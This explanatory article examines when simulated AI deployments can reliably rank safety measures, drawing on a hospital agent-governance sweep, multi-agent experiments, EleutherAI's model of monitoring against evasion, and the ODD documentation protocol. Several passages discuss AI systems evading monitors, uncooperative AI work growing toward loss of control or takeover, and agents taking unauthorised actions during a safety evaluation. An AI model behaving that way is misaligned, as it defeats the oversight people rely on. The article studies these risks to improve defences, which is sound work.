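# When simulated AI deployments can be trusted to rank safety measures

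## What a deployment sweep is and what it is meant to decide

A simulated deployment is a computer model of an AI system in use. Researchers build one to study what would happen if the system were deployed, either before it is deployed or without connecting it to anything real. In a sweep, they run the simulation many times, and between runs they change a number, an assumption about how the simulated people and programs behave, or the safety measure in use. A safety measure is anything a company adds to a deployment to reduce harm, such as regular audits or a monitor that watches the system's actions. The researchers then rank the measures by how much harm occurred under each. Companies and regulators want this ranking to help them choose between measures, because they cannot afford them all.

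Many of these deployments involve AI agents. An agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that responds to written instructions) that can use software tools to take actions such as editing files, sending emails or updating a patient's record.

In a simple example, a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a month. Without safeguards, an agent does something harmful in 0.5% of them, such as deleting a file it shouldn't touch, so there are 50 harmful actions a month. The company can afford one of two measures. Measure A is a monitor, a second program that checks each action before it takes effect and stops the harmful ones it detects, a share *r* of all harmful actions. Measure B restricts the agents' permissions, which makes a share *b* of harmful actions impossible. Nobody knows *r* or *b* exactly, but the company's best estimates, the central values, are 0.7 and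 0.6. With these values, 50 × (1 − 0.7) = 15 harmful actions still get through under the monitor and 50 × (1 − 0.6) = 20 under restricted permissions, so the simulation ranks A first.

That sum can be done by hand. A simulation becomes useful once the company adds what the sum leaves out, such as agents that try again after the monitor stops them, or a busy week in which alerts pile up unread. The program then simulates the month task by task, and each execution of the program is called a run. Random draws determine which tasks go wrong and which harmful actions the monitor misses, so one run may end with 11 harmful actions under A and the next with 19. The seed is the number that fixes those draws, and a second run with the same seed and settings reproduces the same month.

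*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations that deploy several agents together, divides such a simulation into four parts: the environment the agents act on, the agents themselves, the channels and databases that connect them, and the controls, such as access limits and monitoring. To rank safety measures, an experimenter varies the controls and holds the other three parts fixed, then varies those parts to check whether the ranking can be trusted.

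### A sweep of hospital safeguards

Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026) ran a sweep of this kind in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*. They were worried about hospitals that acquire agents department by department until nobody knows which ones are running or who is responsible for them. They simulated three hospitals with 150, 400 and 800 beds, which start with 4, 10 and 22 agents and add more each month. Seven kinds of problem can affect an agent. In any month, it has a base chance of 8% of drifting outside its approved role, 5% of losing the person responsible for it, and 4% of receiving a prompt injection, which is text an attacker plants to hijack its instructions. Some of these risks are higher for agents with more access to patient data or more clinical importance.

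Each hospital then goes through six simulated months under each of four regimes. The first has no governance, and the second does little more than keep a register of agents. The third applies a light version of the general AI risk framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the fourth is a five-layer scheme that Prakash and colleagues designed themselves. The main experiment ran each pairing of hospital and regime 1,000 times, for 12,000 runs in total. The five-layer scheme ranked first, cutting the rate of incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance. In the middle-sized hospital, it ended at 0.12 incidents per agent per month, against 0.24 under the light NIST regime.

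The share of trouble that each regime detects was an input to the simulation. Prakash and colleagues assumed 78–92% for their own scheme and 25–50% for the light NIST regime, so the order of those two was nearly settled before the first run. They are open about this and call the results projections, not observed performance. The new information from the runs is how much of the advantage remains as the number of agents grows, or when a hospital adopts the scheme slowly.

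### Why not try the measures on the real thing?

A company cannot test two safeguards under identical conditions by deploying one after the other. If it uses the monitor in March and restricted permissions in April, the tasks will be different in April, the model may have been updated, and staff may have changed what they ask the agents to do. Any difference in harm between the two months could be due to these changes as well as to the change of safeguard.

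Splitting the tasks at random between the two measures avoids most of these problems. When harms are frequent and minor, a randomised trial is the better tool for a company that can run one. But agents often share files and systems, so an action in one half of the trial can spoil the work in the other half. A trial also produces information only as harmful actions occur. That is tolerable when the harm is a badly formatted spreadsheet, but much less so when it is a leak of patient records. For the rarest and worst harms, the company would be waiting for the event it wants to prevent.

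Testing an agent on live systems before release has the same problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out that an unreleased model with access to live systems could leak information or do damage during the test. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reports a real case in which agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

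Sometimes there is also no real deployment to study. Prakash and colleagues used a simulation because no hospital yet runs its agents under their scheme, so nobody has data on how it performs.

People disagree about what the results are good for. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a paper on AI governance, values simulation for exposing unintended consequences and the ways people adapt to a rule, and explicitly not for prediction. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends trying interventions in simulation before deployment but treating the results as hypotheses to test. This is good advice for exploratory work, but it fits a ranking less well. A company that buys the monitor because it came first in a sweep is relying on a prediction that the monitor will let less harm through than restricted permissions would have. The prediction is modest because it doesn't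 specify an amount, but if it is false, the company will have spent its budget on the wrong safeguard.

### Replay and synthetic simulation

The situations in a simulation have to come from somewhere, and the two main sources have different weaknesses.

In a replay simulation, researchers take real situations from an earlier deployment and have a different model produce the response, as Williams and colleagues did with past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI has since used simulation to compare models. In the system card (the safety report published with a model) for GPT-6 Astra, it reports a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

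Replay has the great advantage that nobody has to imagine what users ask for, but it becomes less reliable once the new behaviour departs from the recorded behaviour. If the company in the example replays last month's tasks, the monitor is fairly easy to test, at least at first, because the company can show it the recorded actions and count how many of the harmful ones it flags. Restricted permissions are harder to test. An agent that finds a folder locked might give up or look for another way in, and the record doesn't show what would have happened next, so somebody has to supply that part. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the agent's tools, and they note that the original record helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path.

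A synthetic simulation generates its situations and actors from equations, rules or language models instead of taking them from records. The hospital sweep is synthetic, and so is the model in EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, which uses a set of equations to compare interventions against a loss of control over AI development. A synthetic simulation can cover deployments that do not exist yet, which a replay cannot do, but it contains only behaviours that somebody built in or that a language model happened to produce.

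*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) shows how much such a choice can matter. It uses an agent-based model, in which many separate actors follow rules and their interactions produce the overall outcome. Honest, opportunistic and deceptive agents propose dealings to one another. The experimenters sweep over audit rates, taxes and other controls, with five seeds for each setting. One control charges agents for the harm their dealings are likely to cause. Increasing that charge reduced total welfare from +262 to −67 but did not change toxicity, the expected harmfulness of the dealings that went ahead.

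This result is weak evidence against charging for harm, because the agents in this experiment did not adapt. The charge reduced their payoffs without changing their behavior, so it had little chance of making anyone safer. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge this and cite companion work in which the same kind of charge, paired with adaptive mechanisms, lowered toxicity and raised welfare. Whether the measure looks useful therefore depends on what the model's builder allows to respond to it.

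Language models offer a way to avoid writing the rules by hand. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave a team of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, the job of building software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000, but the researchers had designed the task so that it could not do both. They compared how strongly the software favoured safety when it was built by one agent and when it was built by a team. They then added safety measures to the team one at a time, typically with about 30 runs for each combination of model and measure.

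A written safety specification combined with a designated safety lead was the most reliable remedy. The safety lead alone came next, though its results were uneven on two of the five models. Neither a group chat nor having the agents review one another's work reliably helped. Nobody told these agents how to respond to a safety lead, so the problem with Aiersilan and Savitt's fixed actors does not arise here, but the hospital setting and the impossible pair of goals are still invented.

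### Sign, order and size

A ranking can include three kinds of claims, which need different amounts of evidence. A sign claim is that a measure helps or harms. An order claim is that one measure beats another. A size claim is about how large the effect or the difference is. For the company with 10,000 tasks, "the monitor reduces harm" is a sign claim, "the monitor beats restricted permissions" is an order claim, and "the monitor leaves five fewer harmful actions a month" is a size claim. Sign and order claims made without a size are called directional claims.

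Prakash and colleagues make all three. Their scheme lowers incidents compared with no governance (sign), it does better than the light NIST regime (order), and it lowers incidents by 56–63% (size). They also tested what happens when a hospital loses interest halfway and the scheme gets stuck at about 74% of its full effectiveness instead of climbing to 97%. In the middle-sized hospital the incident rate then rises from 0.111 to 0.186 per agent per month. That is still below the 0.24 of the light NIST regime, and well below the rate with no governance, so the sign and the order both survive. The size does not: a cut of about 60% becomes a cut of roughly a third. (Prakash and colleagues describe this as losing about 80% of the benefit. Their own incident rates imply something nearer half.)

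Directional claims are appealing because they can hold even when the simulated failure rates are wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulation's failure rate by a safety factor to get the rate to expect in real use, with a larger factor where the simulation is less trustworthy. If the company picks a factor of three, the monitor's 15 harmful actions become 45 and the 20 under restricted permissions become 60, so the monitor still does better. But this assumes that the same factor suits both measures. If the simulation understates harmful actions more for the monitor than for restricted permissions, the monitor needs a larger factor, which could reverse a lead as small as 15 to 20.

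The company's directional claim, A before B, could be wrong in four ways. The monitor may have come first by chance, because there were few runs. The estimates of *r* and *b* may be far enough off that the true values are in the opposite order. The program may leave out something that matters, such as agents that learn to get past the monitor. Or the simulated company may not match the real one, whose agents may face different tasks and cause kinds of harm that never occur in the simulation.

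## Building a model that can compare safety measures fairly

The design of a simulation can bias a sweep before anyone runs it. The builder decides what counts as harm, how many months to simulate and what each safety measure does inside the program, and any of these decisions can favor one measure over another. This usually happens by accident, when the builder picks whatever is easiest to program and one of the measures happens to do well under that choice.

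### Decision, outcome, horizon and baseline

A comparison needs a decision-maker and a complete list of options. The company in the example can afford a monitor or restricted permissions. If it could also afford a modest version of both, simulating only the two full versions could miss its best choice. Health economists check for such gaps. *Endoscopic ultrasound staging in patients with gastro-oesophageal cancers*, a review of economic studies of a cancer scan, uses a checklist to check whether the modellers name the decision-maker, evaluate every feasible option, and justify leaving any out.

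The builder then has to choose an outcome to count. Suppose the company's 50 harmful actions a month are 25 leaks and 25 deletions. The monitor catches 90% of leaks but only 50% of deletions, while restricted permissions prevent 40% of leaks and 80% of deletions. Overall, the monitor still stops 70% and restricted permissions 60%, as before. On average, 2.5 leaks and 12.5 deletions get past the monitor, compared with 15 leaks and 5 deletions under restricted permissions. If every harmful action counts the same, the monitor is better, with 15 harmful actions a month against 20. If a deletion does twice as much damage as a leak, restricted permissions are better, with damage equal to 25 leaks against 27.5. A programmer who just counts harmful actions is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that leaks and deletions do equal damage.

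Counting only harm also favours the strictest measure, since switching off all the agents would get a perfect score. Kerr, Baxter and colleagues (2016), in *Prioritizing management actions for invasive populations*, had a similar problem when ranking ways of controlling 14 invasive plant species. Of the managers who gave them rankings, 80% cared about off-target effects, which none of the study's other metrics captured. The study also shows how much depends on the threshold for success. Every action helped by slowing the plants' population growth, but only 66% made a population shrink, and the remaining third would have disappointed a manager who wanted the plant gone.

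In the hospital sweep, Prakash and colleagues compare their regimes on seven indicators, only one of which counts incidents. Another is the share of agents' tool calls with a recorded policy decision, and their own scheme records these decisions by design. A safety measure can score well on that indicator without preventing any harm, though a hospital may well want the records.

The time horizon can also change which measure ranks higher. Suppose staff get used to dismissing the monitor's alerts, and its catch rate falls by two percentage points a month. The monitor lets through 15 harmful actions in the first month and one more each month after that, while restricted permissions let through 20 every month. The monitor lets through fewer harmful actions in total over six months (105 against 120), but more over twelve (246 against 240).

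Most of Prakash and colleagues' comparisons use only the last of their six months. Their scheme starts at half its full effectiveness, so these comparisons leave out the period when it was weakest. They chose six months because anything longer would depend on assumptions nobody can calibrate yet, which is a fair and common reason. *Methodological and Procedural Considerations for Developing Decision Analytic Models*, a review of economic models of newborn screening, says the horizon should be long enough to capture all of an intervention's effects, which for a newborn usually means a lifetime. It cites earlier reviews in which fewer than half of the studies did this, often for lack of long-term evidence. It also suggests presenting results for several horizons side by side. In a simulation this takes almost no extra computation, because the program has already computed every earlier month.

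The last of these choices is the baseline, which is what happens without the measure. A baseline borrowed from another company can produce the wrong ranking. If this company's 50 harmful actions are really 10 leaks and 40 deletions, 21 get past the monitor and only 14 get past restricted permissions, so the ranking reverses even though neither measure has changed.

A baseline can also be too bad or too good. Almost any scheme looks impressive against no governance at all, so Prakash and colleagues rightly treat the light NIST regime as the more informative comparison, although they designed that rival themselves and gave it no automation specific to agents. Reid and colleagues suggest baselines that already exist, such as the system's own earlier performance or a human team doing the same work. At the other extreme, a baseline that is already safe leaves little room for improvement, so a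 measure may seem useless only because it had little to fix. When Srinivasan and colleagues repeated their experiment on a recommendation-system task, teams without any added measure already averaged 0.75 on the safety score. The choice of language model explained 24% of the variation in safety there, against 5% in the sepsis task, which left less for the safety measures to explain.

### When the finding was an input

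Each measure also has to be written in a form the program can execute. In the example, each one is a single number, the share of harmful actions it stops. This is crude because restricted permissions and the monitor work differently. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) hypothesized before its experiments that checks enforced by ordinary code, such as permissions, would stop nearly 100% of the actions they cover in every trial, while checks that depend on a model's output would be imperfect and vary from trial to trial. Giving the monitor its average catch rate every week removes its bad weeks, which makes it look more effective than it is if harm is worst when many errors get through at once. Assuming that the list of forbidden actions has no gaps likewise makes restricted permissions look more effective than they are.

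A more serious problem is circularity, where someone enters a measure's benefit into a simulation and then reports it as a finding. If the company enters a benefit of 0.7 for the monitor and 0.6 for restricted permissions, runs the simulation 1,000 times and reports that the monitor stops more harmful actions, it has learned nothing about monitors. Every simulated result follows from its inputs, but a result is circular only when a reader could have predicted it from the input for that one measure, without running the simulation.

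The hospital study gives enough detail to test its main results this way.

| Reported result | What went in | What the runs added |
|---|---|---|
| The five-layer scheme detects 62–74% of problems | Detection of 78–92%, times a gradual ramp-up | Almost nothing |
| It has fewer incidents than the light NIST regime | Detection of 78–92% against 25–50% | The size of the gap, but not its direction |
| It withdraws retired agents' credentials in 3.1 days, against 15.5 | Automated retirement of agents, in the five-layer scheme only | Nothing about direction |
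| Its advantage survives 50% more problems | A rate of problems common to all regimes | Little, since all regimes get worse together |
| Fast growth in agents trims its cut in incidents from 60% to 57% | Growth rates and the ramp-up | An interaction that is hard to see in advance |

The detection result is the clearest case. Over the six months, the scheme's assumed effectiveness averages 78% of its full value. Multiplying the assumed detection rates by 0.78 gives 61–72%, and the exact result should be slightly higher because there are more agents in the later months, when assumed effectiveness is higher. Prakash and colleagues report "observed" detection rates of 62–74% and conclude that their layers provide coverage that a simple register cannot, but these rates only reproduce the numbers they put into the program.

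The paper describes the scheme's advantage as robust after varying how often problems occur, how fast the number of agents grows and how quickly hospitals adopt the scheme. But it never varied the detection rates directly. The closest test was slow adoption, in which the scheme reaches only 72% of its full effectiveness. Its detection rate is then 56–66%, still above the highest rate assigned to the light NIST regime, so as expected it still had fewer incidents (0.198 per agent per month against 0.24). The only event in the model that could have made the scheme perform worse than the light NIST regime is an outage of its central system, which cuts detection by 70%. An outage has a 0.5% chance of happening each month and occurs in about 3% of runs.

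The scheme may still be good. Detecting more problems probably prevents more incidents, and a scheme built for agents probably detects more of them. But the authors already believed this, and their 12,000 runs have not made it any more likely. They could have run a simple check by giving both regimes the same detection rates and seeing whether any difference remained.

The better remedy is to measure the input. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for agents. The method is to intervene at randomly chosen points while an agent works, for example by having someone verify its current output. Because the points are random, differences in the final result can be attributed to the interventions, and a fairly small set of such records is enough to estimate the effect of many different rules for when to intervene. A company could do this with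 its monitor on low-stakes tasks and use the estimate in its simulation in place of a guess.

### EleutherAI's race between monitoring and evasion

Another way to avoid assuming a safety measure's benefit in advance is to model the process that produces it. The equations from the research group EleutherAI derive how much harm monitoring prevents from a contest between systems that hide misbehaviour and the people and systems that look for it, rather than taking that number as an input.

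The model describes AI systems that work on building later AI systems. EleutherAI divides this work into two pools: cooperative work, which helps people oversee and correct the next generation, and uncooperative work, which makes the next generation harder to oversee and tends to make it uncooperative too. The uncooperative pool starts at 5% of the total, and the model tracks this share as AI takes over more of the work from people.

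The pool grows in two ways. First, some cooperative work produces uncooperative systems by accident, through oversights or badly understood training. EleutherAI calls this leakage and puts its rate at 0.062, or about 6% of cooperative effort. Second, uncooperative work reproduces itself, and EleutherAI assumes it does so exactly as well as cooperative work.

Monitoring and fixing limit the pool. Let *m* be the stock of misbehaviour that monitors have learned to recognise, and *e* the stock of ways to escape notice. Monitoring then covers a share *m*/(*m* + *e*) of current misbehaviour. EleutherAI estimates this share at 50%. The stock *e* grows partly because uncooperative systems work on evasion, and partly because bigger, more automated systems are harder to inspect even if they aren't trying to evade notice. Developers then fix known problems at a rate *ρ*, and in the long run they have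 fixed a share *ρ*/(1 + *ρ*) of them. EleutherAI sets *ρ* at 1.27, based on how fast scores for known kinds of misbehaviour fall from one Anthropic model to the next. The fixed share is therefore 56%, so today's safeguards intercept 0.56 × 0.50 = 28% of uncooperative work.

In words, the central equation is:

new uncooperative work = (1 − share intercepted) × (leakage + self-reproduction)

As new systems replace old ones, the pool's share of all work moves towards its share of new work, and it settles when the two are equal. At the central values it settles near 25%, which can be checked by hand. When a quarter of the work is uncooperative, evasion reduces monitoring's coverage from 50% to about 34%, so developers intercept only 19% of new uncooperative work. Before interception, leakage from the cooperative 75% adds about 0.05 and self-reproduction adds 0.25, for a total of 0.30. Of this,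 81% gets through, which is 0.24. Total new work is about 0.96, because some fixes discard the work they catch, so the pool's share of new work is 0.24 divided by 0.96, or 25%.

EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk, a threshold it admits is somewhat arbitrary, and looks for single changes that would bring the share below it. About three times as much monitoring would be enough, as would fixing known problems about six times as fast. Even if developers fixed every known problem immediately, though, the share would only fall to about 8%, because they cannot fix problems nobody has noticed. Solving the same equations with perfect monitoring coverage gives a share of about 5%, because problems still wait in a queue to be fixed.

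These values are for the very long run. On the central path the share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour overtakes human labour, and it takes more than five years to pass 20%. EleutherAI lets AI labour grow by a factor of roughly 10<sup>95</sup> to find where its sampled futures settle. This is a sensible way to solve the equations, but it assigns no value to measures that only delay the rise in the share. For instance, making human developers more careful has no effect on the final share, because human work eventually becomes a negligible part of the total. A government that wanted three more years to prepare might still value such a measure highly.

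EleutherAI is frank about how little evidence supports some of the numbers. It lists several that matter to the outcome but rest on weak proxies and broad theoretical arguments:

- how much misbehaviour monitoring covers today, and how that is changing
- how much better uncooperative systems are at evasion than cooperative ones are at monitoring
- how well uncooperative work reproduces itself
- how much leakage there will be once AI does most of the development
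- how AI compares with people at building monitoring tools

It sets the evasion advantage to 2, while noting that there is no strong reason why the value should not be 10. The share of caught work that fixes throw away has the least evidence of all the numbers, but varying it from 0 to 1 made little difference. David Johnston, the model's main author, writes in a companion essay, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, that the model would tip from a 25% share into a complete takeover if uncooperative work reproduced itself 3–4% more effectively. Johnston therefore puts little weight on the model's outputs as predictions.

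### Three times as much monitoring or six times as much fixing?

In the model's equations, tripling monitoring brings the uncooperative share to just under 10%, while tripling the fix rate brings it only to about 12.6%. This seems to support the natural reading of "three times" against "six times", which is that monitoring is the better measure to improve.

The model cannot rank monitoring and fixing by cost because it leaves out what AI developers now spend on each. Suppose they spend *M* a year on monitoring and *F* on fixing, and that results grow in proportion to spending. Tripling monitoring then costs an extra 2*M*, and six times as much fixing costs an extra 5*F*, so monitoring is the cheaper way to get below 10% only if *M* is less than 2.5 times *F*. If developers now spend $1 million on each, monitoring is cheaper, at $2 million extra against $5 million. If they spend $4 million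 on monitoring and $1 million on fixing, fixing is cheaper, at $5 million extra against $8 million.

The threshold changes again if returns diminish. Elsewhere in its report, EleutherAI considers the possibility that research results grow only with the square root of spending. Tripling monitoring would then take nine times the money, and increasing fixing sixfold would take 36 times, so monitoring would be cheaper as long as *M* was less than about 4.4 times *F*. EleutherAI assumes that results grow in proportion to spending when it recommends roughly tripling safety investment.

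Doubling both monitoring and fixing may be better than either single change, but EleutherAI's search doesn't consider combinations. By the same equations, it brings the share to about 8%. If returns are proportional, this costs an extra *M* + *F*. For developers who spend $2 million on monitoring and $1 million on fixing, that is $3 million, compared with $4 million for tripling monitoring and $5 million for six times the fixing, and it lowers the share further. Halving leakage would also bring the share below 10%, but EleutherAI treats leakage mostly as an uncertain fact about the world and not as something to invest in. Its options therefore leave out reducing accidental misbehaviour in training, even if a laboratory has a promising way to do it.

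Ecologists made this mistake with endangered animals and corrected it. They had long used a measure called elasticity, the percentage change in a population's growth rate when one of its causes, such as adult survival, changes by 1%. Managers were supposed to work on whichever cause had the highest elasticity. Baxter, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Accounting for management costs in sensitivity analyses of matrix population models*, added the cost of producing each change. Based on elasticity alone, the best plan for both of their species, the helmeted honeyeater (an endangered Australian bird) and the koala, was to improve survival. With costs included, the best plan was to protect nests so that more honeyeater chicks hatched, and to manage births and survival together for the koala. *Applicability and limitations of sensitivity analyses* also warns wildlife managers not to rely too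 heavily on proportional changes without asking whether the changes are realistic and feasible. In the weed study, Kerr and colleagues defined cost-effectiveness as the reduction in growth rate per dollar spent per hectare, and found that ranking the actions by price alone gave nearly the same order as ranking them by cost-effectiveness.

Safety measures cost money, but they also disrupt harmless work. Of the company's 10,000 tasks a month, 9,950 are harmless. A monitor that wrongly stops 2% of them interrupts 199 harmless tasks while stopping 35 harmful ones, and someone has to sort them out. Restricted permissions also get in the way. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* predicted that validation, permission checks and requests for confirmation would slow routine work. In EleutherAI's model, however, fixes are never applied to cooperative work by mistake, so extra monitoring causes no disruption.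 EleutherAI acknowledges that this makes the model poorly suited to capturing the drawbacks of control. A reader of Johnston's essay raised a related doubt, asking whether the detectors were supposed to become more sensitive without becoming less precise.

An equal-cost comparison therefore starts from a budget. The company works out how much of each measure $1 million buys, counting the staff time and lost work the measure causes as part of its cost. It then puts those quantities into the simulation and repeats the process for a few other budgets. If it doesn't know the prices, it can report the price ratio at which the order changes, such as the 2.5 above, so that someone who does know them can decide.

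### Who is allowed to adapt

Some of those who work under a safety measure will adapt to it, and this can reverse how measures rank. A model that lets agents learn to get past the monitor, but never lets them look for a way around a locked folder, favours restricted permissions over monitoring, and the reverse choice favours monitoring. Leaving out adaptation altogether also biases the comparison, because it favours whichever measure is easier to evade in real life.

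In the hospital sweep, problems arise at rates that depend on the agent but not on the regime. The simulation therefore leaves out attackers who change tactics when a hospital introduces strict controls, and impatient departments that start running unregistered agents. Both reactions seem likely in practice, and both would hurt the strictest scheme most.

The uncooperative systems in EleutherAI's model adapt, which is why coverage drops from 50% to 34% as their share grows, but the people don't. Policy stays the same however much misbehaviour they observe, whereas real developers and governments might slow down or move money into safety. This undervalues monitoring, since an important reason to monitor is to get a warning and act on it. Leaving out false alarms overvalues monitoring, and the model gives no way to tell which effect is larger.

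Experiments with real agents suggest that these responses are too large to ignore. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) studies safeguards that forecast the consequences of an action before an agent takes it. It separately records whether the agent revises its proposal after a warning, whether the safeguard lets the action through, and the final outcome. A simulation that counts every stopped action as a prevented harm leaves out what the agent tries next. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) keeps the agents' goals, task and prompt format the same and changes only the rule about consequences. In groups of Gemini 3 Pro agents, changing only who bears the loss moved the measure of collective safety by 60 percentage points. Several patterns reversed in groups using other models, so a builder cannot safely copy a response observed in one model into a simulation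 of another.

### How much detail?

There is a good case against making the model more detailed, even though each of these problems seems to require additions such as different kinds of harm, false alarms, budgets and agents that learn.

In a simple model, a reader can find the assumption that produces a result. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to check EleutherAI's 25% and the limit on faster fixing. EleutherAI defends its approach by pointing to epidemic curves, climate energy balances and bank stress tests, which reduce complicated systems to a few quantities that matter for a decision. Adding detail also requires more data, and Reid and colleagues observe that a more elaborate simulation may look more like a realistic system in general but be harder to calibrate to any particular one. *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI*, which presents a large model of AI development and international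 governance, concedes that combining so many uncertain and controversial claims makes its result somewhat arbitrary.

The argument for a more detailed model is that a simple one may be unable to represent how a safety measure works. Every fix in EleutherAI's model depends on somebody first observing the misbehaviour. Restricted permissions can work without this, since a locked folder stops an agent whether or not anyone knows what it was trying to do. EleutherAI lists the model's inability to represent such measures among its limitations. The company choosing between a monitor and restricted permissions therefore can't use this model to compare them.

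EleutherAI gives all uncooperative work the same ability to reproduce itself, which can also hide a danger. If some of it reproduces better, that part will gradually take over the pool and make the whole pool harder to contain. Epidemiologists faced a similar problem with models that gave every infected person the same constant chance of recovering at each moment. Models that split the infection into stages tend to fit real outbreaks much better. EleutherAI also let leakage and self-reproduction fluctuate over time. In its main set of sampled futures, 35% stayed below the 10% line. This fell to 25–29% with moderate fluctuations and 20–27% with large ones, depending on how extreme the occasional swings were.

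The honeyeater study suggests a way to combine simple and detailed models. Baxter and colleagues first used algebra to find the best division of the budget in a simple model. They then built a second model that followed individual birds and included crowding, geography and random changes in the environment. Protecting nests was the most cost-effective plan in both. This agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone, because the simple model's result held when they added the details it had left out.

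When a simulation is used to rank safety measures, the details worth adding are those that affect the measures differently. For example, separating leaks from deletions is useful because the monitor works better against one and restricted permissions work better against the other. The hospital simulation also has twelve types of agent, from a scheduling bot to a sepsis monitor. Some types run into more problems than others, but this pattern is similar under all four regimes, so including it does little to separate them.

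## Documenting the simulation so that others can check it

One line of arithmetic was enough to show that the hospital scheme's detection rates were really inputs, but only because Prakash and colleagues had published both the rates and the speed of the ramp-up. Many modellers publish less. Ecologists took up agent-based models in the 1990s and social scientists around 2000, but neither group had an agreed way to describe them, so readers often couldn't tell from a paper what the program did.

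In 2006 the ecologist Volker Grimm and 27 colleagues proposed ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details), a standard format for describing simulations. An ODD is written in ordinary prose, with equations where they help, and should let someone rebuild the program without seeing its code. In *The ODD protocol*, Grimm, Berger and colleagues (2010) reviewed the first 54 papers that used the format, clarified terms that people had misread, and added two design concepts, one of them learning. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020) revised the format again in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*. They now ask modellers to name the real-world patterns their model should reproduce, and encourage them to give reasons for design choices and link the text to the code. They also argue that ODD suits almost any simulation, and cite people who have used it for models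 built from differential equations.

### The seven elements, filled in

*ODD Guidance and Checklists* (Grimm, 2020) sets out what belongs under each element. The right-hand column below is a short ODD for the company choosing between a monitor and restricted permissions.

| Element | What the modeller has to disclose | The company's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and patterns | The question, and the observations a usable model should match | Which measure lets through fewer harmful actions over twelve months, for the same money? Without either, runs should show about 50 a month, half of them leaks, as in the company's logs. |
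| 2. Entities, state variables and scales | What the model contains, what can differ or change, and how much time it covers | Tasks (harmless, leak or deletion; first or second attempt) and the measure in force (its current catch rates). Twelve monthly steps of 10,000 tasks. |
| 3. Process overview and scheduling | What happens in each step, and in what order | Agents do the tasks one at a time. The measure stops an action or lets it pass. A stopped agent tries once more. After the month's last task, the monitor's catch rates fall. |
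| 4. Design concepts | Which results the modeller imposed, who adapts or learns, where chance comes in, what the program counts | Imposed: the share each measure stops. Agents try again under both measures but never learn. Chance decides which tasks go wrong and which actions a measure misses. The program counts leaks and deletions separately. |
| 5. Initialization | The state of everything at the start | A new monitor at its full catch rate, or a complete set of permissions. |
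| 6. Input data | Outside records that drive the model as it runs | None. Every month has the same number of tasks. |
| 7. Submodels | Every equation and parameter value | In month *t* the monitor stops a share 0.92 − 0.02*t* of leaks and 0.52 − 0.02*t* of deletions. Permissions stop 0.4 of leaks and 0.8 of deletions. |

Some of these entries can decide the ranking even though they look minor. For example, the last step of the schedule lowers the monitor's catch rates after each month's tasks. Leaving second attempts aside, the monitor then lets through 195 harmful actions over ten months, compared with 200 under restricted permissions. If a second programmer lowers the rates before each month's tasks instead, the monitor lets through 205 and ranks below restricted permissions.

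The rule about trying again matters even more. If the company had written only that "stopped agents try again", a reader could have taken this to apply to the monitor alone, since an agent might well give up at a locked folder. Assuming a second attempt is as likely to be stopped as the first, that reading gives 23.5 harmful actions in the first month under the monitor and 20 under restricted permissions. If agents try again under both measures, the figures are 23.5 and 30, so the monitor ranks first instead of second.

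The fourth element also guards directly against circularity, because Grimm asks modellers to separate results that emerge from the actors' behaviour from results that the model's rules impose. If the company answers honestly, it will say that it imposed nearly all of them. Writing that down will make it harder for the company to present the monitor's advantage as a discovery.

### Long, and often filled in badly

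People who use ODD don't always follow it. In their 2010 review, Grimm and colleagues found that 75% of the papers got at most one of the seven elements wrong, while 11% got four or more wrong. The input data element was missing from 24% of the papers, and in another 13% it listed ordinary parameters. Many descriptions of the schedule didn't make clear the order in which the program handled the actors or when it updated their variables, and that kind of gap changes the company's ten-month result.

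Grimm and colleagues suggest in the 2020 update that modellers tend to describe the model in their heads, which is always simpler than the program. Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does." They also accept the complaint that ODDs are long. An ODD typically takes five to ten pages, and one for a complicated model can exceed thirty or forty. Journals often move it to a supplement, where reviewers may read it less carefully or not at all, so authors wonder why they should write one. Grimm and colleagues propose putting a short narrative summary in the paper and the full ODD in a supplement.

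The inventors of ODD designed it to make simulations easier to replicate and believe it helps, but neither their 2010 review nor their 2020 update tested this. In the review, they judged whether papers followed the format, but did not check whether anyone could rebuild the models. In the update, they concede that some ODDs still lack the detail a programmer would need. The argument for ODD is therefore mostly common sense. Nobody can reproduce a retry rule that the author forgot to mention, and attempts to rebuild published models do sometimes fail.

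The company could test its description cheaply by asking a programmer who hasn't seen the code to rebuild the simulation from it, then checking whether the rebuilt version ranks the measures in the same order. Grimm recommends a smaller test, rebuilding only the key parts in a spreadsheet from the written description. The company should also publish the code, which many modellers think is the only fully reliable account of what a program does. Grimm and colleagues point out that even code can behave differently with other software libraries or hardware, so modellers should record the library versions and hardware they used.

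### Where each number came from

Under the seventh element, modellers also state where each parameter value came from. When the simulation is used to rank safety measures, it helps to grade these sources. A value is calibrated if the modeller fitted it to data from the deployment in question, anchored if it comes from related evidence, and stipulated if the modeller simply chose it.

| Parameter | Value | Source | Grade |
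|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of tasks | 0.5%, half of them leaks | The company's own logs | Calibrated |
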